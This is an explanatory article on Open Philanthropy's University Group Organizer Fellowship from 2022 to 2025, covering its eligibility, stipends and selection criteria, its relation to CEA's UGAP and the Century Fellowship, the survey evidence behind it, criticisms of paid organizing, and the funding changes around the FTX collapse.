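# Open Philanthropy's University Group Organizer Fellowship, 2022–2025

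## What did the fellowship pay for, and how did it differ from UGAP and the Century Fellowship?

The University Group Organizer Fellowship was a grant program that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy opened in 2022 for people who ran university student groups. It paid for organizers' time and their groups' running costs. Most of the groups dealt with effective altruism or the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The program ended in two steps, with Open Philanthropy passing the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism at the end of 2024 and the AI safety groups to Kairos, a small nonprofit, in July 2025.

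### The funder and the student groups

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and Good Ventures remained its main funder. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after the fellowship had ended. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

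Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its older causes include global health and farm animal welfare. Many members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so they are concerned with global catastrophic risks, which could endanger billions of people. For the Open Philanthropy team behind the fellowship, these were mainly advanced AI and pandemics. The team specialized in capacity building, meaning grants to increase the number and effectiveness of people who work on a problem, rather than grants for the work itself.

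The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports EA groups and runs the movement's conferences. In a typical term, an EA student group recruits on campus in the first weeks and then runs an eight-week introductory course, alongside other events and sometimes a retreat. Participants usually spend one to two and a half hours a week on set material and then meet in groups of four to eight for a 60- to 90-minute discussion led by someone more experienced, according to CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*. Groups often call this course an "introductory fellowship", but it is separate from Open Philanthropy's grants to organizers. AI safety groups may run reading groups on that subject instead.

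### Who could apply, and for what

Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained the program in a forum post in August 2022. Students and non-students could apply from any college or university in any country, except a few jurisdictions where Open Philanthropy found grantmaking sensitive or very difficult. Bergal and Zabel contrasted this with an earlier CEA program that covered fewer universities and only EA groups. The new fellowship was open to groups on longtermism, existential risk, rationality (the study and practice of sound reasoning), AI safety and forecasting. EA groups still qualified, including those whose members cared mainly about present-day causes such as global health.

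In the fellowship's early terms, Open Philanthropy described its scope as "improving the long-term future". The later terms referred to preventing global catastrophic risks and named AI, biosecurity, effective altruism and forecasting. In practice, the vast majority of the money that didn't go to EA groups went to AI safety groups, according to Eli Rose, who worked on the program from its first year (Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*).

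The fellowship paid for group expenses and for the time of part-time and full-time organizers. Expenses were commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year and covered things such as event food, publicity and retreats. When the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the EA groups, it noted that groups had been able to move this money around as needed, whereas its own expense grants came with detailed guidelines and set amounts for particular items.

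Most organizers worked 15 hours a week or less. To qualify, an individual had to plan to organize for at least ten hours over the semester. A group's leader could request pay for helpers who worked under ten hours a week without having each of them fill in a form. Bergal encouraged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to consider applying, even if they would have done the work unpaid. Full-time organizers were rare, at least in EA groups, which had two when CEA took over their funding in the summer of 2024.

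Under the later terms, fellows could spend up to 10% of their grant time on learning. For example, an AI safety group organizer might read machine learning papers, and an EA group organizer might study neglected global problems and careers relevant to those problems. Introductory or low-quality material did not count.

### Pay

Open Philanthropy at first set pay as a full-time annual salary and prorated it for part-time work. Starting pay was $45,000 to $80,000 a year for undergraduates in the United States and $60,000 to $95,000 for everyone else. Those ranges were still in circulation in August 2023, when readers of *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) discussed them. Almost no undergraduates worked full-time, so almost none received these sums. At 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours), the undergraduate range works out to about $21.60 to $38.50 an hour and the other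 range to about $28.80 to $45.70.

By December 2024, Open Philanthropy was quoting hourly rates, typically $21 to $27 for undergraduates and $25 to $32 for other part-time organizers in the United States. In Britain, the rates were £15 to £19 for undergraduates and £18 to £23 for other part-time organizers.

An undergraduate who organized for 10 hours a week over a 15-week semester would have received a stipend of roughly $3,250 to $5,800 under the early terms and $3,150 to $4,050 under the later ones. The top of the range fell by about 30 percent, while the bottom barely changed. Both ranges were guides, and Open Philanthropy adjusted individual grants for the cost of living and for the organizer's role and experience.

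Under the later terms, the baseline stipend for full-time organizers in the United States was $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to 25% more for work that needed technical expertise, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Open Philanthropy generally paid stipends as lump-sum grants, and fellows were neither its employees nor its contractors. It did not pay for work already done. At the start of 2025, it stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates but continued to pay graduate students and full-time organizers of groups outside EA.

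### How Open Philanthropy chose organizers

Applications had no deadline. Applicants filled in a form about their background, the hours they planned to work, the group and its plans, and the money they wanted. References were optional. Those who passed a first screen might have to answer further questions in writing or on video, or go to an interview. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within six weeks. In 2022 each application had a primary evaluator from a team of five, and the evaluators relied heavily on the opinions of references and outside advisors, especially in fields they knew less well. Organizing experience could help an applicant but was rarely decisive. Rejected applicants could reapply, but the team would not normally reconsider them within three months.

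Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend less than an hour on a late version of the application form, *University Group Funding*. In that version, it also asked for the number of "engaged members", roughly those who took part at least once every two weeks. Anyone who wanted money for an overnight retreat had to promise to have a code of conduct that covered sexual misconduct.

Bergal listed four qualities that mattered most in an organizer:

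- being truth-seeking and open-minded;
- understanding the group's subject well, or knowing where one's understanding ran out;
- having enough social skill that most people would not find the organizer highly off-putting;
- genuinely caring about the group.

She added the last of these after a reader objected that hard-working, friendly philosophers who did not care about the group's aims would qualify under the original list. She listed ambition, conscientiousness, friendliness and good strategic judgment separately, as welcome but not essential.

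Bergal deliberately ranked ambition low, and suspected that she felt more strongly about this than others in the field. She argued that an organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas does limited damage in a small group, but one who is also energetic and entrepreneurial can misrepresent those ideas to many more people, put off promising students and affect the culture of the wider community. She preferred groups with a small core and a lot of serious discussion to groups that spent most of their effort on recruiting. When a reader asked whether she would rather increase organizers' truth-seeking or their ambition, she chose truth-seeking and said the choice did not feel close, partly because organizers had recently heard a great deal about ambition already. She wished for more ambition, rather than more truth-seeking, in the organizers of local rationality groups.

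She relaxed the requirements for truth-seeking and understanding if the group already had another core organizer who met them and wanted the applicant on board, if the job was behind the scenes with little student contact, or if the group was geographically and culturally far from the movement's centers. In such distant places, simply making people aware of the ideas would do more good, a better candidate was less likely to appear within a few years, and a weak organizer would have less effect on the community elsewhere.

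These qualities are all hard to measure, and the method depended on the judgment of a handful of staff and the people they consulted. Bergal acknowledged that the bar might be too high or too low. In the program's first months, through early August 2022, the team offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60 percent. She took this to mean that most applicants so far had met her conditions.

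Open Philanthropy put the fellowship's total funding from 2022 to April 2024 at about $5.87 million. Recipients' groups were in more than a hundred locations, so the average was a little over $50,000 per location for the whole period. The universities included Harvard, Oxford, Stanford, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, the University of Nigeria and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. A few of the groups were for cities, including Leipzig and Albuquerque.

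### The two neighboring programs

Open Philanthropy gave these organizers money but almost no other support, with no mentoring or retreats. Bergal expected to send groups that wanted such help to other organizations. The main one was CEA, which provided it through its University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), started in 2021. Open Philanthropy launched the Century Fellowship at about the same time as the organizer fellowship, but for far fewer people.

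| | University Group Organizer Fellowship | UGAP | Century Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Open Philanthropy | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| Purpose | Pay for organizing and group expenses | Start or revive an EA group | Back promising people early in their careers |
| Typical recipient | Part-time student organizer, new or experienced | First-time student organizer | Full-time fellow, seldom an undergraduate |
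| Money | Stipend by hours worked; $2,000–40,000 a year for the group | Stipend for most main organizers; group expenses | $100,000 or more a year for two years |
| Mentoring | None | Regular calls with an experienced organizer | Advice from funders and founders |
| Selectivity | 47 of 78 offered funding by August 2022 | Slightly lower bar than the organizer fellowship | Much higher bar |

### UGAP

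UGAP was meant to take a campus "from a couple of interested organizers to a mid-sized new EA group", according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Applications open*. New organizers received training, a handbook, a plan for their first semester and a mentor who had run a university group. Mentors met them weekly for the first one to three months and every two weeks for the rest of the semester.

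UGAP's fourth round, in autumn 2022, covered 63 groups in 21 countries and 112 organizers, of whom 104 received a stipend, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Retrospective*. About a fifth of the participants had more experience than CEA normally expected. The round took up about 0.9 of a full-time staff position. The 58 organizers who rated how likely they were to recommend UGAP to a new group gave an average of 9.04 out of 10, and 56 rated their mentors at an average of 8.7. Organizers named mentoring, the resource guide and the stipends as the most valuable parts, with the mentor meetings first.

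High ratings show that participants liked UGAP, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what happened on campus. In CEA's own survey, 20 organizers described what their semester would have looked like without UGAP, and ten said it would have been much the same. Eleven said they would still have run an introductory course, six said they would not have, and three said they would not have been organizers at all. (The answers overlap because the question was open-ended.) Almost all said they would have felt less supported or less confident.

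CEA also asked how many "highly engaged" effective altruists the groups had produced that semester, and organizers at 27 groups reported 55 to 66. CEA distrusted the measure and assumed that organizers overcounted. Its very rough guess was that 15 to 25 people would not have become so involved without the groups. CEA was also unsure how much the stipends mattered to organizers it thought highly of, though some had mentioned them, and it considered making stipends optional or need-based.

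UGAP's selection criteria were similar to those of Open Philanthropy's fellowship. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?*, Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) wrote that UGAP's bar was usually slightly lower because its support cost less and was more introductory. UGAP had 85 applications and 43 participants in its autumn 2023 round, a smaller proportion than the 60 percent of applicants the fellowship accepted early on. But the two applicant pools were different, and CEA had by then raised its bar because less money was available. CEA thought most of the applicants it rejected were not yet able or comfortable enough to talk about complicated EA ideas.

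A student could start a group with a UGAP mentor and a small stipend, then apply to Open Philanthropy for a larger grant. By September 2023, that possibility was one reason for CEA to consider limiting its own stipends to people in need.

In late 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) merged UGAP into its Organizer Support Program (OSP), which had until then mentored established groups, and suspended the guaranteed stipends. CEA said that the merger reduced overhead and that it believed the stipend money could do more good elsewhere. In 2024 the combined program took in 189 organizers from 34 countries. It was still running in 2026, with a round due to begin in July, and by then also accepted city and national groups. It offers workshops, templates and at least three meetings with a mentor, but no stipend.

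### The Century Fellowship

The Century Fellowship supported a person more than a project. Open Philanthropy judged applicants mainly on their aptitude, ambition and commitment. It expected fellows' plans to change and let them make changes without permission as long as they kept working toward the program's goals. Base pay started at $100,000 a year for two years. Fellows also received $10,000 a year for personal development, $14,050 a year for health insurance if they lived in the United States, travel money, and office space for at least a month. They could also get seed funding for a new organization with up to five full-time collaborators.

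Supporting student groups was one of several uses of the Century Fellowship. Bergal and Zabel hoped that it would support exceptionally strong full-time organizers and help make organizing an attractive career. A fellow who worked with relevant university groups automatically had $100,000 a year for group expenses, two and a half times the top of the usual range under the organizer fellowship. Many applicants who fell short of the Century Fellowship's bar received ordinary grants for their plans instead.

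The 2022 cohort had eight members. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 over two years for seven of them, an average of about $270,000 each, and another program funded the eighth. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford's EA group, worked on university programs about AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Olivia Jimenez, a former head of Columbia's EA group, did outreach at technical universities and started a $25,000 research contest. Julia Karbing, who had run the Oxford group, founded the AI Safety Hub to build up the field, and Open Philanthropy gave the Hub a further $203,959 in two grants. Other fellows had little to do with student groups. For example, Hjalmar Wijk went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to work out which capabilities pose the greatest risks.

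Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for the Century Fellowship on 14 September 2023. It had concluded that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost every case, so a separate program was a poor use of staff time. It said this mattered more than recent changes in available funding. The program has not reopened. Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, which the organization keeps online under its new name, Coefficient Giving, still carries the closure notice and mentions no concrete plans to bring the program back.

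## Why did a funder of work on catastrophic risks pay for student groups?

Open Philanthropy's capacity building team thought university groups were a good place to find people who would go on to work on risks from AI and pandemics.

### From a shortage of people to better-paid organizers

Claire Zabel, who led the team, wrote in a March 2022 update that, in her experience, most of the projects the team considered important had more trouble finding people than money. These projects needed people who shared their aims and were well suited to the work, so she was willing to spend heavily to bring in more of them.

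Bergal and Zabel applied this to students when they announced the fellowship that August. Many people doing work that Open Philanthropy valued said a student group had been one of the main influences on their path. Some groups had helped far more such people than others, even at the top universities, and Zabel inferred that moderate differences between organizers could matter a great deal. Organizers had to lead discussions of difficult subjects, mentor other students, run large events and deal with personal conflicts, usually without a manager and while studying. Zabel hoped that better pay and longer support would attract and keep people who were good at this, and that more groups would become strong as a result.

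*Bad omens in current community building*, a critical post on the same forum, pointed out that EA jobs tended to be "massively oversubscribed" and that only some kinds of talent were scarce. Zabel also acknowledged that there were many more applicants than jobs, although employers competed for the most promising candidates. A student group therefore eased the shortage of people only if it produced candidates these employers would otherwise have struggled to find.

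There was some early evidence that money could strengthen a group. CEA reported that after it made a grant to Emma Abele, an organizer at Brown University, her group went from no "highly engaged" members to 37 within a year. But this was a single case, and the organizer decided who counted as highly engaged.

### Saving time rather than money

Zabel wrote that her team had come to prioritize "time-effectiveness" over cost-effectiveness in most cases. She meant reaching the team's goals while using as little time as possible from people committed to effective altruism, even if that cost more money.

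As an example, Zabel compared 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, with a scholarship. A grant to 80,000 Hours pays for advisors, who spend many hours talking to people about their careers. A scholarship goes straight to the student and uses little of anyone else's time. She expected direct payments such as scholarships to achieve less per dollar but more per hour of skilled work.

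Suppose two grants would bring the same number of people into the field. One costs $50,000 and takes 200 hours of skilled work, while the other costs $100,000 and takes 20 hours. The second is better if an hour of that work is worth more than about $280. Zabel wanted a reliable exchange rate between hours and dollars, but without one, she treated hours as the scarcer resource.

This favored open calls, in which individuals apply to a standing program for fairly short-term support. By March 2022 the team already had such programs for undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding and new university courses. The organizer fellowship followed the same pattern, with a form, a lump-sum grant and no mentoring. Zabel also wanted her staff to spend less time assessing grants and more time creating things to fund, because the fifth evaluation of a grantee taught them much less than the first.

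The principle suited student groups less well than scholarships, though, because running a group takes a lot of time, and a strong organizer was often the sort of person whose time Zabel wanted to save.

### What the surveys found

In the 2022 announcement, Zabel cited research on people who worked on the projects Open Philanthropy ranked highest. By the measure she preferred, EA groups received 6 to 7 percent of the credit these people gave to all EA and related sources for their current path. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that share, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. The total excluded influences unrelated to the movement, such as family or temperament.

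These figures closely match Open Philanthropy's survey of September to November 2020, which Eli Rose wrote up the following year. Open Philanthropy invited only people whom staff and their advisors knew and expected to do a lot of good, mostly through work on the long-term future. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Open Philanthropy offered them $200 each for answering the questions, which probably took about three hours.

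Respondents first listed anything in their lives since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important items. They then rated 34 organizations, authors and other influences connected with effective altruism. A rating of "helped a lot" counted for ten points, "helped" for three and "slightly helped" for one, with matching negative scores for hindrance. In some results, the team gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought would do more good.

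Student groups received 4 or 5 percent of the points, which is a larger share than it sounds because none of the 34 influences received more than 10 percent. EA groups of all kinds ranked first or tied for first when respondents answered without prompting, but fourth or seventh when they answered from the list.

The credit was also concentrated in a few groups. Rose (2021) reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 percent of all the points that went to groups, or 53 percent with the weighting. Rose noted that these groups were older than many others and had had more time to influence people. Still, the fellowship later funded groups in more than a hundred locations, and the survey offered much less evidence about most of them.

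Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a broader survey of the movement with about ten times as many respondents, also found that groups mattered. In it, 25.6 percent of respondents named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good. More named personal contacts (38.7 percent), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1 percent) and GiveWell (32.1 percent).

Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023, this time with 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at research and policy organizations. Bergal (2026) published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. When respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without prompting, 82 (25 percent) listed a university group. This was the most common answer, ahead of 80,000 Hours at 20 percent and the Effective Altruism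 Global conferences at 12 percent. Sixty percent listed at least one program or organization that Open Philanthropy was funding.

The 25 percent is a share of people, while the earlier 4 to 5 percent is a share of credit, so comparing them does not show that groups had become more important. Bergal also warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building, and that people may have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. The answers mostly reflected events from 2020 to 2022, and the fellowship opened only in 2022, so they provide very little evidence about its effects.

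### What self-reported credit leaves out

Both surveys asked people who had entered the field, or were well on the way, what had brought them there. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". They included little about people who had started towards the field but changed course, and almost nothing about people whom a group had put off entirely. They also did not count students who attended for a term without any lasting effect, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate or a cost per success.

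People also find it hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Bergal that without Harvard's AI safety group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Catherine Brewer, who joined Open Philanthropy after Oxford, guessed that being around people there who were thinking about AI safety made her seriously interested in it perhaps six months earlier. Both might list a university group among their top influences, though Kaufman describes a change of direction and Brewer mainly a head start. Bergal acknowledged that she had partly cherry-picked these accounts.

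CEA tried to estimate this difference for 145 members of groups that had received ten of its major grants in 2019. It judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas. It rated the group's effect on what they did as weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. By this estimate, groups had made a moderate or strong difference to about 15 percent of the members surveyed. CEA thought these grants were somewhat less promising than its later ones, but the result still suggests that far more members go on to act on a group's ideas than change course because of the group.

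### What higher pay would have to achieve

Zabel made the financial case for the fellowship with a hypothetical raise in an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour. Leaving aside the risks of higher pay, she was "pretty confident" that the raise would be worth the money if it made a campus five percentage points more likely to have a very strong group instead of a median one. She added that a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

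If a group has three organizers who each work ten hours a week for 30 weeks a year, they work 900 hours in all, and the raise costs $13,500 a year. For 20 such groups, it costs $270,000. If the raise increases each group's chance of being very strong by five percentage points, that money produces one extra very strong group on average. Open Philanthropy paid about the same amount to support one Century Fellow for two years.

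Whether $270,000 is a good price depends on the people the extra group produces. If a very strong group has ten strong members a year and a median group has four, the money adds six strong members. If a third of those six go on to work on catastrophic risks and would not have done so otherwise, each additional person costs $135,000. The table keeps these assumptions and varies only the effect of the raise.

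| Gain in the chance of a very strong group | Cost per extra very strong group | Cost per additional person in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $1,350,000 | $675,000 |
| 5 percentage points | $270,000 | $135,000 |
| 10 percentage points | $135,000 | $67,500 |

With a five-point improvement, the raise looks like a good purchase for a funder that was willing to spend about $135,000 a year on a single Century Fellow, provided that the additional people are similarly promising and stay in the field for several years. The raise is much harder to defend if the improvement is only one point. It also has to cause the improvement, either by attracting and keeping better organizers or by leading existing ones to do more. And it has to beat other uses of the same $13,500, such as paying for more hours at the old rate.

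Zabel gave no evidence for the figure of five points, which she used only as an illustration. She was not sure the fellowship would have an effect of that size and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years. Open Philanthropy did not publish its cost-effectiveness estimates, which Zabel said were rough and contained sensitive judgments about the value of different kinds of work. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the fellowship passed the organization's own test.

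### Why fund groups outside effective altruism?

Most people on the projects that Zabel's team supported had come to the work through the philosophy of effective altruism, and they had spent years bringing others in the same way. Zabel doubted that they would have chosen this approach if they were starting afresh. Someone newly convinced that advanced AI might soon be very dangerous would probably talk about AI directly with people who had a relevant background. Asking those people to first accept a theory of how to do the most good added a step at which many could drop out.

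She also thought that many people already saw human extinction as obviously terrible and worth preventing, "no fancy philosophy needed". She thought the number of films and novels about saving the world supported this. Farm animal welfare and global health had long attracted valuable people who were not committed to effective altruism, and she saw no reason work on AI should be different. Other students might accept the philosophy but prefer to study one problem in depth.

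Groups tended to be strongest when their organizers knew and liked the subject, so a wider choice of subjects could produce more strong groups. Organizers' pay was also easier to explain in groups that weren't about effective altruism. Many people associate effective altruism with helping the global poor as cheaply as possible, so a well-paid student organizer looks odd. An AI safety group is more closely associated with the technology industry, where high pay is normal, and doesn't imply that its spending is the best possible use of money.

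Zabel supported rationality groups for a separate reason. In March 2022, she worried that many newcomers were adopting EA beliefs without being able to evaluate or criticize them, and she wanted more practice in skills such as estimating probabilities and noticing one's own biases. In the 2020 survey, organizations and writings associated with the rationality community drew negative reactions more often than others did, although some had also helped respondents a great deal.

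Few student groups of these newer kinds existed in 2022, so the team expected to learn a lot by funding some. Recruitment has since moved in the direction Zabel expected, at least for AI. Bergal wrote in 2026 that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that people now more often encounter the subject directly. Much greater public attention to AI contributed to this change, and the fellowship may have too.

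### From longtermism to catastrophic risks

The team's name changed along with this thinking. In March 2022 it was the Longtermist Effective Altruism Movement-Building team, and it paid for the fellowship from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. It was later called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) (Open Philanthropy, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*). By October 2023 it had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023, *AMA*). The wider division, formerly the Longtermism team, had also been renamed Global Catastrophic Risks by then, according to Open Philanthropy.

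Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, had argued a few months earlier that neither idea was "a crux for saving the world", meaning that people could agree on the work without agreeing on the philosophy. For example, a student who cares only about people alive today has good reason to want to prevent a disaster that could kill billions of them. Zabel offered her argument as a personal hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's position, but the new names and the change in the fellowship's stated scope fit it well.

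### Would pay attract the wrong people?

Bergal and Zabel raised several objections themselves, including that higher pay might attract organizers who cared mostly about the money. Zabel did not mind this in principle, since the team was "funding work, not feelings", but she thought that people who shared the team's goals were more likely to do well, to stay when they got a better offer and to keep the group to its purpose. Shared goals mattered more for student groups than for many other jobs because a funder can't easily measure what an organizer achieves. However, the team had also heard of many promising people whom low pay had put off, some of whom had taken up work it considered less valuable. Zabel hoped that her larger staff could spot most applicants who only pretended to share the team's goals.

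Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's EA group, thought the money had achieved little. He called his own pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the job more seriously. He doubted that it made other organizers work much more, since most came from wealthy backgrounds. He also expected a hostile article if the campus newspaper found out. He proposed paying only students who needed the money. Failing that, he would have cut the rate to about $15 an hour if organizers reported that pay had helped somewhat, and ended pay altogether if they reported little or no effect.

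His experience counts against the idea that higher pay makes existing organizers work harder. It is weaker evidence about whether pay changes who becomes an organizer, which was a large part of Zabel's case. Need-based pay would cost less and still help students who would otherwise have to take another job, but a funder would have to identify them. Zabel responded to the concern about appearances by saying that Open Philanthropy would rather explain unusual decisions than avoid them for fear of disapproval.

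### Could the groups do harm?

Bergal held organizers to high standards partly because weak ones might put off promising students. Whether she was right depends on how much lasting damage a poor first impression does, and surveys of people who stayed cannot measure that. In *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives, but considered it rare for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression. 80,000 Hours does this kind of recruiting itself and receives money from the same funder.

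Banerjee was more worried about the students who stayed. In his exaggerated description, the introductory course moved from effective charities and animals to the end of the world and then to AI, and students unconvinced by the later weeks stopped coming. At the end of one course, two of the five participants in his discussion group named AI safety as the most pressing problem, though neither had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and further courses, and did not follow up with the other three. He later regretted this and thought he should have helped them examine their reasons.

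He also criticized retreats, where newcomers might hear confident arguments about AI for five days without time to look up the counterarguments. He came home from one convinced that AI safety was the top priority, and found that people in the movement rewarded him socially for saying so. Most of his evidence came from Columbia, with some from organizers at other selective American universities. He suspected that he was overestimating how much discussion leaders influence students, since those who became most involved may have already held similar views.

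This criticism complicates the survey evidence, because a student who entered AI safety under social pressure could truthfully name a university group as a major influence and would count as a success in both of Open Philanthropy's surveys. Zabel had warned in 2022 that her team might favor grants with impressive numbers over more careful work with a few exceptional people. A reader who replied to Banerjee thought organizers faced the same temptation, because they can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The reader suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, which would leave EA groups freer to discuss other answers. Another reader, who had come to AI safety through EA principles, objected that many others had too, and that pushing them out would harm the movement.

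A more basic objection is that bringing people into AI safety may speed up the development of dangerous AI. One reader of Bergal's 2026 article argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to think about existential risk, and that those efforts had probably done more harm than good if the companies are counted among their results. Bergal replied that the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks should then be counted too. She thought that without that movement, the world would have gained little time and would be less prepared for the same dangers. She also expected any speed-up to be much smaller in the future, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

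## How did Open Philanthropy become the main funder of these groups, and what did the FTX collapse change?

Open Philanthropy had taken over most of the funding for university EA groups by August 2022, three months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. CEA and the EA Infrastructure Fund had both withdrawn from funding these groups that year and sent their applicants to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship. The collapse removed a large funder from the wider field and made Open Philanthropy more selective.

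### CEA and the EA Infrastructure Fund withdraw

Until May 2021, CEA was the main funder of paid work on EA groups. That autumn it started the Campus Specialist program for full-time organizers at a few leading universities, which it called focus universities. CEA closed the program in April 2022, along with a related internship, and referred organizers who wanted to be paid to Open Philanthropy's two fellowships.

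CEA described this as a change of funder and said it was as excited about work at these universities as before. Its groups team had been trying to serve focus universities, new groups elsewhere, and city and national groups at once. Requests for basic support at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year, so the team kept hiring and had little time to experiment. Weekly management calls, a central part of the Campus Specialist program, had helped less than CEA hoped. CEA thought it was doing better with new groups, through UGAP, and with cities. It also worried that it seemed to "own" the field and was discouraging others from trying different approaches.

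In January 2022, CEA asked full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they received on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated 13 types of CEA support 4.2 and eight types of support from others 5.1. The others included Zabel at Open Philanthropy and staff of the EA Infrastructure Fund. Organizers of newer groups at focus universities also rated outside support higher, at 5.4 compared with 4.8 for CEA's.

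CEA warned that the comparison was imperfect. It had divided its own services more finely, which may have lowered their average, and it had designed some of them, such as its retreats, for less involved organizers. A service that a few people find very useful and everyone else can ignore will also get a low average. The sample must also have been small, with full-time organizers from only three universities. The results fit CEA's decision to concentrate on other groups, but they don't show that Open Philanthropy would do the job better, especially as the new fellowship offered no mentoring.

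The handover also changed less than it might seem to, because Open Philanthropy had provided most of CEA's money until 2021. It had been paying many of these organizers indirectly, and now it chose them itself.

In May 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, had started funding groups outside CEA's target universities. In August 2022, it stopped taking applications from university groups eligible for the fellowship. It continued to fund organizers' personal development, organizations that supported groups, and projects that involved several universities.

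The EA Infrastructure Fund had been short of staff for months. Its managers agreed with Bergal that student organizers had an outsized effect on the movement's culture, and they thought a funder with more time for strategy should make these decisions. They expected Open Philanthropy to be somewhat stricter. By their figures, it was accepting about 68 percent of applicants, while the fund had accepted just under 85 percent of university groups. They thought the stricter standard was probably right, but admitted they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy's judgment.

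They also named some drawbacks. Organizers would lose the fund's monthly check-ins, and some might find it more daunting to apply to a funder that controlled so many other grants. With more decisions made in one place, mistakes would also be more likely to be correlated. A second funder that assesses organizers separately can support a good applicant whom the first has misjudged. But the fund was only partly independent, since Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80 percent of its money in 2022.

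Bergal and Zabel had written earlier that month that they did not intend to "cover" the field and wanted others to start projects in it. Zabel worried about slow decisions and poor support, because her team had assigned fewer people to student groups than CEA had. Within weeks, one of the few other funders had left the field.

### A team that was already growing

Open Philanthropy could easily take on these groups because its capacity building team's grantmaking was growing fast. According to Claire Zabel, the team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had already committed more than $65 million in 2022 by March. Zabel was unsure how much it would commit over the full year. A few unusually large grants had raised the 2022 figure, some terms were still unsettled, and part of the money would go to other programs to regrant.

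Little of this spending went to student groups, as it also funded organizations such as 80,000 Hours. The fellowship received $5.87 million from Open Philanthropy up to April 2024, less than a tenth of what the team had committed in the first months of 2022.

### What the Future Fund added

*EA and the current funding situation* put the net worth of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at an estimated $24 billion in early 2022, but cautioned that crypto assets were hard to value. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy could draw on about $14 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna. FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion that year. The fund's interests included AI safety, biological risks and effective altruism.

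By mid-2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $34 million for effective altruism. CEA received $13.9 million for conferences, student groups and online resources. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer program for high school students, and a nine-week summer course on machine learning safety received $490,000. A few grants paid individuals to work with students, including one of $30,000 for six months of work at Harvard. None of the fund's main grant programs was specifically for student organizers.

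The table shows roughly who funded efforts to build the EA movement as a whole, including conferences, careers advice and groups. The records are incomplete and discount some grants to organizations with other purposes, so they do not match Zabel's totals.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Future Fund | Other funders | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.8 million | – | $8.2 million | 52% |
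| 2020 | $14.7 million | – | $5.2 million | 74% |
| 2021 | $33.8 million | – | $17.3 million | 66% |
| 2022 | $66.4 million | $43.0 million | $31.7 million | 47% |
| 2023, to mid-June | $13.8 million | – | $4.5 million | 75% |

Open Philanthropy was already the main funder in 2020 and 2021. Its spending almost doubled in 2022, but its share fell below half because the Future Fund contributed so much. Open Philanthropy seems to have returned to roughly its earlier share in 2023, once the Future Fund was gone, though the figure for that year covers less than six months and omits grants that funders had not yet published.

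### The pause

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fraud behind it soon became public. Some of the Future Fund's grantees never received money they were counting on, and others had to consider whether they might need to return money. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it expected many more funding requests. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments while he and his colleagues worked out how far to raise the bar, the lowest expected value for money at which they would make a grant.

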